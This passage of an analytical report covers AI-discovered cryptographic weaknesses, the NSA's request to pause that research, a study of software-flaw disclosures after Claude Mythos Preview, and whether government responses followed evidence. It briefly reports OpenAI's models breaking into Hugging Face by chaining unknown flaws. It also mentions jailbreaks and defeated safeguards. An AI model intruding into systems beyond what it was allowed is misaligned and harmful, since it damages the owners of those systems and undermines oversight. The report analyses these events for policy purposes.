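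None of these results breaks an encryption system. The 3SUM result cuts the number of steps from roughly n² to n^1.9992, which saves about 1% for a list of a million numbers, before counting any overhead. The 3-SAT result is a much larger improvement in theory, but it describes what happens as n grows without limit. For example, the search for a 128-bit key might be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem with 10,000 variables, most of them representing the cipher's internal steps. A hypothetical algorithm that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would then need about 2^752 steps, while trying every possible key takes at most 2^128. RSA never depended on the hypothesis, because mathematicians have long had factoring methods that are faster than exponential.

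Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, makes the same point about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Even if the answer were yes, the effect on encryption would depend on how fast the solving methods were in practice. The question is still open, despite rumours in November that AI was close to settling it.

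The October results matter as indirect evidence about RSA's security. The main reason to trust RSA is that experts have failed to break it. Because AI has now found methods that many experts thought impossible, their failure is a weaker reason for confidence than it was a year ago.

### The attacks that Anthropic published

Anthropic had already published two attacks on cryptography in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature system, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected systems in use. But the HAWK attack cut the estimated effort to break the system's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and HAWK's designers withdrew it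 from NIST's selection process the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* (2026).

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The main one gives a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It beats earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Against real keys it would take more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe, according to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*

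Anthropic still said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind both standards use. The other three papers raised the company's confidence in unstructured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers that had seen the work before publication, found no practical threat to the current standards.

### The findings that the companies withheld

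The NSA was worried about different findings, which Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. This suggests that they affect older systems such as RSA or elliptic curves, but the companies have not named any.

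VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that private talks with the administration had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so the lag between discovery and response cannot be calculated.

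The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. "Pause" may overstate the request. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of a German news report, says the NSA wanted the companies to do such work only in tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency. The NSA made the request before the public rumours began.

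It is unclear whether the companies complied with the NSA's request. In their statement, they announced restricted access to the findings, tighter security around their most capable models, and new safeguards to stop models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography, but no pause. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, interpreted a sentence saying that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries as apparent confirmation that testing continues, but that sentence only relays someone else's argument. The companies' use of the present tense to describe their testing is better evidence, though small teams could be doing it on the NSA's terms.

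The NSA has published neither its request nor a legal basis for it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responded to the companies' statement by reminding them of their promise in the Accord to act responsibly. But none of the Accord's four layers of controls and audits involves pausing research. VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The June order on voluntary testing gave officials no such power, so they must have relied on the companies' agreement or on another law.

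### What the official assessment leaves open

The reassurance that officials repeated on 3 December came from a joint statement the day before by the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. That statement would be consistent with a threat that is immediate for a few targets, or one that is widespread but three years away. In a separate advisory to operators of national security systems, the NSA called the discoveries and advances in quantum computing a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two descriptions are compatible but give very different impressions of the danger.

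The agencies also assessed the discoveries jointly with the companies that made them. The best outside confirmation comes from Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's NCSC, who told the Financial Times that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid". He saw no immediate danger. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, which works closely with the NSA, so his opinion is not fully independent.

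Some of the July attacks were easier for outsiders to check than others. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. Subtler improvements, such as the AES result, are harder to verify. A computer can check the proof, but experts often still have to decide whether the theorem means what its authors claim.

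Outsiders have no code, proof or theorem to check for the withheld findings. In some cases, the companies could prove an ability without explaining it. For example, a company that could factor a large RSA number could publish the factors, and anyone could multiply them to check. That would not work for a weakness that still takes more computing power to exploit than anyone has used, which apparently describes these findings. The companies could instead show their work to independent cryptographers under a promise of secrecy, as Anthropic did with the lattice papers. Their joint statement mentions no such review of these findings.

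The companies' changes to their own systems are indirect evidence about the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing forward their move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is expensive, so they probably believe their own warning. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced plans on 3 December to move away from P-256, a common elliptic-curve standard. This may hint at which systems are weak, but any move to post-quantum cryptography would eventually replace P-256 anyway.

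### Restricting disclosure or restricting research

Security researchers who find a software flaw normally tell the developer and allow time for a fix before publishing. This is hard to do with a weakness in the mathematics behind cryptography, because there is no single developer to notify and the fix is to replace the cryptography in a vast number of products. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* notes that some devices have cryptography built in so deeply that updating them may require new hardware.

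Anthropic chose how to disclose each finding according to the danger it posed. It disclosed the HAWK attack openly, since nobody relied on HAWK. It shared the lattice papers with cryptographers and the US government first, then published them within weeks. The companies have not promised to publish the December findings. That may be right while so many systems remain exposed, but software developers usually face a deadline for fixing flaws, and there is no comparable pressure here.

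Secrecy also caused problems, as rumours spread for days before Anthropic published the lattice papers. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title, and by the next morning someone had worked out the title from it. The mathematician Elliot Glazer accused everyone who had kept the secret of causing "unnecessary panic". His criticism was reasonable for the lattice papers, which posed no practical danger. thezvi replies that critics wrongly assumed there was nothing else to worry about. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose.

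The case for restricting the research rests largely on the risk of theft. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make further progress. A stolen method of breaking encryption is also more damaging than a stolen list of software flaws, because it works on old messages. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Replacing the cryptography in 2027 would not protect a message intercepted in 2025. Pausing the research would prevent new findings that could leak, so even a short pause might help if organisations used the time to replace their systems.

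The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it might want to keep a useful weakness secret. However, its public advice to quickly abandon vulnerable cryptography is evidence against that motive here.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues against a pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, but treats slowing discovery as a separate matter. People trust a cryptographic system because others have tried to break it and failed, and no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as she discloses in the article, and the two AI companies that cite her have their own reasons to keep working.

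The companies' statement that they found weaknesses separately gives some support to her argument about containment, although they do not say whether these were the same weaknesses. HAWK is the best example of the harm a pause could do. If Anthropic had stopped such work in the spring, NIST might still be considering a system with a serious weakness. It therefore makes sense to keep testing the proposed replacements even if the NSA is right to limit work on systems already in use. But a new mathematical idea may apply to both, and researchers can't always tell in advance.

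### Standards bodies, software makers and banks

HAWK's withdrawal is still the clearest change an AI finding has caused in a standards process. NIST's finalised standards have not changed. The review group urged NIST to standardise more systems based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. It also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each attempt. Those negative results would help defenders choose replacements, and many should be safer to publish than a working attack.

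On 2 December, the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their transition immediately. It also told them to list the cryptography they use, plan replacements for equipment they cannot update, and make sure future systems can switch algorithms easily. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the wider call for faster upgrades.

Much of this was already under way. An executive order in June had brought the federal deadline for completing the transition forward from 2035 to 2030, and new national security purchases already had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Semafor's *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns* reported that Google had warned in March that cryptography needed to be ready by 2029. Under the NCSC's existing timetable, large British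 organisations should have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, responded to the NSA's warning by urging organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster.

Under this advice, organisations must now hurry towards standards in which Anthropic has just lost some long-term confidence. The review group still recommends going ahead because a quantum computer could break RSA with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack would need, and waiting would leave organisations on RSA for longer. The group also encourages hybrids, which combine two systems so that an attacker has to break both.

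Banks have less guidance. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies' joint statement listed financial services among the critical sectors and promised those sectors more contact with the government. It gave no timetable, technical requirements or names of affected systems. As of 6 December, no large bank or bank supervisor seems to have announced a new deadline. A bank that wants to act now can list where it uses older cryptography, starting with records that must stay secret for many years, since those would still be valuable if stolen today and decrypted later.

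## What happened to software flaws and attacks after April

The warnings about Claude Mythos Preview are now eight months old, so they can be checked against events, unlike the December warnings about cryptography. In April, officials feared that attackers would soon use such models against banks and other essential services. Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England said that Mythos might "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (quoted in Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). Nothing on that scale seems to have happened, but the number of known software flaws has risen enormously.

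### More flaws on the public record

Software makers and researchers publish the flaws they find in a shared register, the CVE List. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 5,649 new entries in April and 17,223 in November, compared with 3,009 in November 2025. High- and critical-severity flaws made up about 45% of the total in April and 46% in November, so trivial flaws do not explain the growth.

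Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws in June and 2,500 in July across 21 large software makers and open-source projects. The highest monthly count before Anthropic's announcement was about 490. Part of the rise may come from more people looking for flaws, and the count doesn't separate organisations that had Mythos from those that did not.

Results from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, allow a closer comparison of two models. Its engineers fixed 22 flaws in Firefox 148 after a search with Claude Opus 4.6, and 271 in Firefox 150 after a search with an early version of Mythos Preview, according to a Mozilla post reproduced in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). The post doesn't give a budget for either search, so greater effort may partly explain the 12-to-one ratio. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s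 Mythos* (2026) reports that Mozilla also said an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs. This barely weakens the result, because no team of people had found them.

Anthropic said on 22 May that it and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. This is the largest figure and the hardest to check, because most of the flaws are still unpublished. In Anthropic's separate scan of open-source software, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed only 62% as that severe. If the partners relied on the model's ratings in the same way, the true figure would be nearer 6,000.

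### Comparing firms with and without the model

A before-and-after count credits Mythos with everything else that changed in the spring. Difference-in-differences is a method for removing some of those other changes. It compares the growth in a group that received something with the growth in a group that did not. In this invented example, the figures are flaws published per month:

| | Before | After | Growth |
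|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with the model | 20 | 50 | 2.5 times |
| Firms without it | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |

If the number of flaws published by the firms with the model had grown only as fast as the other firms' number, they would have published 30. They published 50, so the estimated effect is 20 extra flaws, or 67% more. The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups' numbers would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

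Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, applied this method to 13 Glasswing firms. Twelve were launch partners, including Anthropic, and the other, IBM, joined in May. He compared them with 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers, because Anthropic's terms barred Chinese companies from using its models throughout the period he studied. His main comparison runs from October 2025 to September 2026.

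Mosk found that the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms (0.784 on a natural-log scale). That is about 36 extra flaws per firm per month, on top of an earlier average of 29. The uncertainty is large because the study covers only 13 firms, and a cautious 95% interval runs from about 40% to 240%.

This estimate gives CrowdStrike, which publishes almost no flaws, the same weight as Microsoft. Mosk's alternative calculation, which gives more weight to firms that publish many flaws, implies that disclosures roughly tripled.

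High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely without a password about doubled, so the extra flaws were not mostly minor. Firms also don't seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and credited finds by the firms' own security teams rose from about four per firm per month to 32.

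Outside researchers responded too. Many of them earn bounties by finding flaws in other companies' software, and they now had to compete with security teams that had Mythos. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers with no such history, but about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were no more likely than the comparison group to stop reporting altogether.

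Part of that shift may have begun before April, because established researchers' reports on Glasswing code were already falling slowly during 2025. The change per person was also tiny, with even researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code reporting only about one fewer flaw there every two years. Meanwhile, total outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credits in 2024.

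### Whether the fixes kept up

Mosk found no slowdown in fixing. For flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a bounty programme, reported to software makers, he could rule out a delay of more than about 13% at the Glasswing firms. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users. But these figures leave out flaws that nobody has disclosed yet, so a queue of unfixed flaws could be growing without appearing in the data.

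Part of the queue of unpatched flaws is visible in open-source software. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's count misses some patches that maintainers release without an advisory, but probably too few to close the gap.

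In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of giving details. The security firm VulnCheck (2026) found that Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories but its ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws. The ledger has since grown a good deal, so the complaint about secrecy is now weaker than the one about patches.

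A patch also protects only the people who install it, and Mosk has no data on installation. It can temporarily increase the risk to everyone else by showing attackers where the flaw is.

### How much of the increase was due to Mythos

Anthropic chose some of the world's largest software makers as partners, and they might have pulled ahead of Chinese router makers anyway. Chinese firms also publish far fewer flaws and must tell a ministry about each flaw within two days. Mosk checked for some of these problems and found that the two groups did not diverge significantly before the partners got access. A test that treated April 2025 as the launch date showed no effect. He also found no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules in 2026.

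A comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, gives a much smaller increase of about 40%. These firms resemble the Glasswing partners more closely, but the comparison has to stop in May, before Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos and before most of the growth. If any of the 26 were among the unnamed organisations with access in April, the 40% figure is too low.

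The most important check is for the effect of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public on 5 February. Chinese firms could not use that model either, so it might explain some of the gap between the groups. When Mosk allowed for a separate change at the Glasswing firms from February, his estimate for Mythos fell from 0.784 (an increase of 120%) to 0.486 (about 63%). His estimate for the February change was 0.452 (about 57%). Taken at face value, Mythos accounts for only about half of the total increase.

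That may understate Mythos's effect. Mosk's February indicator applies alone for only two months, February and March, and the launch partners were already using Mythos in March, so the indicator probably picks up some of Mythos's effect. The version that gives more weight to firms with many flaws still attributes about 85% of the increase to Mythos.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because after April the Glasswing firms received usage credits and could buy newer public models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, that their Chinese competitors could not. The 63% includes any effect of those credits and models. Mosk's study is good evidence that firms with the best American AI found many more flaws, and reasonable evidence that Mythos was a large part of the reason. It doesn't show what Opus 4.6 would have found with the same money.

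### Did attackers use the extra flaws?

Attackers also read the CVE List, so publishing twice as many flaws could have given them twice as many targets. Mosk checked this against two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms.

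The number of exploited flaws did not change significantly, so the lower share does not show a drop in attacks. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's newly published flaws from the Glasswing firms within three months of publication. The share can fall simply because companies publish more flaws. If attackers exploit 7 of 500 flaws, the share is 1.4%. If companies then publish another 500 that no one exploits, the share halves, but customers are no safer from the original seven.

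The fall in the share is uncertain, and Mosk calls it suggestive. Only eight Chinese flaws in the main window met the three-month test, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms. In the comparison with the 26 large non-Chinese firms, the one-month fall could be due to chance, although the three-month fall was clearer.

He also says the counts rule out a doubling of attacks. That holds for exploitation within three months, where the 95% interval runs roughly from a fall of two thirds to a rise of 40%. But for exploitation within one month, the interval extends to a rise of about 160%. The counts cover only flaws published up to May, before the biggest increase in disclosures. They also don't measure how many companies each exploited flaw hurt, which can range from one to thousands.

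### What the national figures show

The UK's NCSC published its annual review, covering September 2025 to August 2026, on 3 November. The review counted 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed the centre's support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026) puts the previous review's count of nationally significant incidents at 204.

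If the NCSC counted both years in the same way, the number of worst incidents fell by more than half. That would be hard to reconcile with a wave of AI-driven attacks, but seven of the twelve months came before Anthropic's announcement, and the totals don't separate those months from the later ones.

techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) reports that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible. This is only limited reassurance, because April's warnings were mainly about familiar attacks becoming faster and cheaper. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* (2026) reports that attackers were increasingly using AI in that way. In November, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months (ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (2026)).

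One serious AI attack happened in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. They chained together at least three previously unknown flaws, according to Epoch AI. No criminal was involved, and it was not the kind of attack officials had described, but it is evidence that models can break into systems this way outside a laboratory exercise.

### Did the restriction help?

Mosk's results suggest that giving Mythos to defenders helped them. He can't tell whether keeping it from everyone else helped, because he has no public release to compare with.

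*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to model software attack and defence. A defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, then wait for users to install it. An attacker needs only a working exploit, and can build one from the patch. If both sides get a better AI model at the same time, both work faster, but the attacker still has fewer steps. The defender gains a temporary lead by getting the AI model first.

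The logic is sound if defenders use their lead to get patches installed, but the open-source figures on that are discouraging. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because Landolt and colleagues used a panel of language models to estimate each side's abilities. People who rely on Chinese routers gained much less from the restriction, wherever they live.

### Judging a warning by what follows

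A quiet eight months is what one would expect if Anthropic and the officials had exaggerated. It is also what one would expect if they were right and companies fixed enough flaws in time. Suppose someone in April thought three possibilities equally likely (the percentages are invented):

| Possibility | Chance of no disaster by December | Probability after a quiet eight months |
|---|---|---|
| The warning was exaggerated | 95% | 44% |
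| The danger was real and the response worked | 90% | 42% |
| The danger was real and the response failed | 30% | 14% |

The quiet period is strong evidence that the response didn't fail, unless attackers simply need longer to get and use such models. It does little to show whether the warning was exaggerated or effective.

Other data would be more informative:

- **Matches with attackers' finds:** When attackers turn out to be using an unknown flaw, Anthropic and its partners could check whether Mythos had already found it. Frequent matches would mean that fixing the model's finds was preventing real attacks.
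- **Fewer zero-days over a longer period:** The Glasswing firms have about four a month between them, or 24 in six months. Chance alone could move that total anywhere from about 15 to 34, so even a substantial improvement would take a year or more to show.
- **Installation records:** Software makers could compare break-ins on machines that had installed the new fixes with break-ins on similar machines that had not.
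- **Older models with the same budget:** If Opus 4.6 found most of the same flaws for the same money, Anthropic exaggerated what was special about Mythos at finding them, even if the danger from AI in general was real.
- **Attacks once comparable models are easy to get:** If exploitation then rises for Chinese routers but not for the Glasswing firms' products, the danger was real and early access probably helped. If it rises for neither, the warning looks exaggerated. This will take patience, because the first evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw in a Chinese product typically arrives about 175 days after publication.

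## Did the responses follow evidence or announcements?

It is easier to work out why officials reacted to Claude Mythos Preview than whether they were right to, because most of the dates are public and officials treated some similar models very differently. Eight months without a disaster can't show whether the reaction was right.

### Three explanations and what they predict

If officials followed the evidence, they would probably have acted soon after independent tests, treated equally capable models alike and changed course when test results changed.

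The responses may instead have followed announcements. If so, a striking warning from a company would prompt a response whether or not anyone had tested the model, and an equally capable model that came without a warning would prompt a much weaker one.

The responses may instead have followed political and practical events, such as a scheduled meeting, a dispute or an election. If so, their timing would match those events more closely than the risk, and officials would mostly adopt measures that someone already wanted.

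A single response can have several causes. An announcement may get officials' attention, the measure itself may come from an old plan, and a test result may persuade the remaining doubters.

The idea that governments follow attention owes a lot to *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972), an essay on environmental policy. It described an "issue-attention cycle" in which a problem "suddenly leaps into prominence", stays there briefly and then fades, still largely unresolved. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists Downs's five stages: a period before the public notices the problem, alarmed discovery, growing awareness of what a solution would cost, declining interest, and a period after the public has moved on. That study also found that government organisations are busiest during or just after the peak of public concern. Gupta (2015) quotes Downs's claim that perceived crises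 reflect this cycle more than they reflect changes in real conditions.

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* explains when policy can change by distinguishing three streams: problems that people notice, policies that experts have worked out, and politics, such as elections and public opinion. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens for a short time. Those who miss it "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along" (a later edition, quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*). Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that attention often moves on before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so the solutions that succeed tend to be ones that already existed.

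Thomas Birkland studied what opens such windows. His "focusing events" are sudden, rare and attract intense attention through their size or "because of the harm they reveal". His early work was about disasters, and his definition required the public and policymakers to learn of the event at about the same time. The Mythos announcement only partly fits this definition. It revealed a possible harm, but nobody had suffered it, and Anthropic had told officials first. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, disclosed in July, fits better.

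### The dates

The table counts AISI's post of 13 April as the first public independent test of Mythos Preview. A negative number means the response came first. The table doesn't count the three days between Fable 5's launch and the export-control order as a lag, because officials were reacting to a jailbreak that Amazon reported to them on 11 June. *The Law of Stop* (2026) treats the order as the start of government intervention.

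| Response | Risk claim | First public independent test | Days after claim | Days after test | Did it change when the evidence did? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's move to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, 27 February | Amodei's public refusal, 26 February | None | 1 | – | No. The department dropped its main technical argument in March and kept the designation |
| US bank meeting, 7 April | Mythos Preview, 7 April | 13 April | 0 | −6 | No known change |
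| Bank of Canada meeting, 10 April | Mythos Preview, 7 April | 13 April | 3 | −3 | No known change |
| UK ministers' letter, 15 April | Mythos Preview, 7 April | 13 April | 8 | 2 | No known change |
| White House order on voluntary testing, 2 June | Mythos Preview, 7 April | 13 April | 56 | 50 | It became weaker as the evidence became stronger |
| Export-control order, 12 June | Amazon's private report, 11 June | None | 1 | – | Yes, after 18 days, but on unpublished tests |
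| ECB letter to banks, 7 July | Mythos Preview, 7 April | 13 April | 91 | 85 | No known change |
| The Accord, 29 September | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | None, only a short outside investigation | 70 | – | Too early to tell |
| NSA advisory on cryptography, 2 December | The companies' statement, 5 December | None | −3 | – | Too early to tell |

AISI published its test of Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic's announcement, so the two lags in each row differ by exactly six days. For a response in May or June, we can't tell from the dates alone which event officials were reacting to. Only a response within those six days can separate the two. The table has two such responses, the bank meetings in the United States and Canada, and both happened before any public test.

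Lags also depend on the type of response. Bessent and Powell needed a few phone calls, while an executive order needs several agencies to agree on a text. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues), Raul Brens Jr. of the Atlantic Council put the gap between the Mythos announcement and a coordinated US response at roughly two months. He asked whether 30 days of early access would be enough for institutions that move even more slowly. The question matters because rival models can catch up within weeks.

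The British letter is the best case for the view that responses followed evidence. Kendall and Jarvis cited AISI's test two days after it came out, and presented the institute as a source of "independently verified" assessments. But they asked companies for measures the government already recommended, so the test seems to have changed the audience and urgency of the advice more than its content. They last updated the letter on 22 April, eight days before AISI published its comparison with GPT-5.5.

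The harshest measures had the least public evidence behind them. The ministers' letter was not binding, and it rested on a published test. The supply-chain designation shut Anthropic out of government work and the export-control order took two products off the market, but neither measure rested on a published test. Officials may have had better evidence in private. But a court made public much of the department's reasoning for the designation, and it contained no evidence that Anthropic planned to sabotage anything. This is some reason to doubt the export-control order too, although the NSA did at least look at Amazon's findings.

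The clearest conflict between evidence and policy came in May. On 13 May AISI published its results for the newer, stronger version of Mythos Preview (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Eight days later President Trump cancelled the signing of his testing order, and the version he signed in June cut the maximum period of early access from 90 days to 30.

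The cut is hard to explain as a reaction to the evidence, though it was not necessarily a mistake, since someone can accept AISI's results and still think 90 days too long. Chatham House attributed it to lobbying. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called it a likely compromise between officials worried about security and those sympathetic to the industry.

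### What happened after GPT-5.5

On 30 April AISI found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as an early version of Mythos Preview. Anyone could buy GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had not presented it as too dangerous to release. If officials followed the evidence, it should have worried them at least as much as Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use.

No government seems to have summoned bank chiefs or written to every business in the country about GPT-5.5. The White House did appear to respond. Four days after AISI's result, The New York Times reported that the administration was considering an order on testing new models, and the next day CAISI announced agreements with three more developers.

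But four days is too short for AISI's result to have caused this. Axios reported that a related plan for the Department of Defense to test models was "fairly far along", and that it was unclear whether officials would update the plan to account for either model. CAISI's agreements also extended earlier ones.

Around the same time, officials were treating the two companies differently. The White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios. Meanwhile, OpenAI was helping federal agencies, state governments and foreign allies sign up for versions of its models with fewer restrictions on security work.

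Some of this difference was defensible. OpenAI had put strict safeguards on the version it sold to the public, although AISI defeated them. Officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers, and *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that this was an important reason for stalling the wider rollout. That concern had little to do with how dangerous the model was. It also makes the two cases harder to compare, because OpenAI may have had more computing power.

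Epoch AI explains that later tests showed the version Anthropic gave its partners deserved more concern than the April comparison suggested. Officials with private access may have known this in April, but public tests did not show it until May, after the unequal treatment had begun.

In late June OpenAI limited the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, reportedly because officials feared similar cyber risks. OpenAI had not issued a warning on the scale of Anthropic's, so the request is hard to explain as a response to an announcement. But officials had just shut down two of Anthropic's models and had a strong reason to look closely at whatever came next. Anthropic's announcement seems to have drawn attention to a whole class of models and led officials to scrutinize OpenAI's two months later.

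### The warnings of 2025

Companies had issued serious warnings before. Anthropic added stronger safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July. In November Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign.

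The general direction of US policy changed little. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, describes an administration that promoted rapid development and discouraged prescriptive safety measures throughout this period. The White House still opposed regulation in the legislative framework it published on 20 March 2026, 18 days before the Mythos announcement, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*

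Officials did not necessarily ignore the warnings. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included measures on biosecurity, though Trump had ordered the plan in January, before any of these announcements. The government's testing unit was already checking models for biological risks. After the espionage report, a House committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Other officials may have acted privately. But none of the 2025 warnings seems to have started a change of course like the one that began in April 2026.

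This is hard to explain if the responses followed evidence, because the espionage report described real attacks, while the Mythos announcement described what attackers might do. But Anthropic was the main source for the espionage report. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than the model the spies had used, so an official who cared most about future danger could reasonably have worried more in April.

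The 2025 warnings count equally against the announcement explanation. Anthropic made two of them, and one concerned biological weapons, a subject likely to attract attention, so an announcement is not enough by itself to prompt a response. In April Anthropic also refused to sell its best model, named software that every bank runs, and enlisted some of the world's largest companies to help fix it. Refusing to sell is usually more convincing than a press release because it costs money, although a company short of computing power gives up less revenue. OpenAI had also withheld GPT-2 in 2019, with no comparable response, so the partners and the specific flaws probably mattered too.

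*The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes a national security contact who told Rinehart, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." Rinehart, who had worked on AI policy for nearly a decade, found this annoying but fundamentally true. The remark is an exaggeration, since the United States and the United Kingdom had both been testing models for years, but it is more accurate about who was paying attention.

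### Private briefings and plans already drafted

Anthropic had briefed senior US officials before it announced Mythos, RTÉ reported, so a government response on the day of the announcement may not have been a reaction to it. Before then, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also questioned technology chiefs about AI security, according to Torre News' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026).

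Officials who were briefed privately were responding to evidence only if they had also tested the model or seen someone else's results. Otherwise they were relying on the developer's account, which they had heard sooner than everyone else. Anthropic had been talking to CAISI, so a government test before 7 April is possible, but nobody has published one.

The bank meeting also depended on convenience, since most of the chief executives were already in Washington. If they had been at home, Bessent and Powell might have held a call instead, or met them a week later, when AISI's results were available. Convenience can explain why the meeting happened on that day but not what it was about, so this is weak evidence against the other two explanations.

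A bigger problem in identifying a single cause is that a large share of the 2026 measures already had advocates or precedents. This fits the definition of a policy window given by Commons Library, a resource for campaigners, as a chance for advocates to push their "pet solutions". The NSA had reportedly wanted export controls on Anthropic before Amazon found the jailbreak, and the British security schemes and CAISI's testing programme both predated Mythos.

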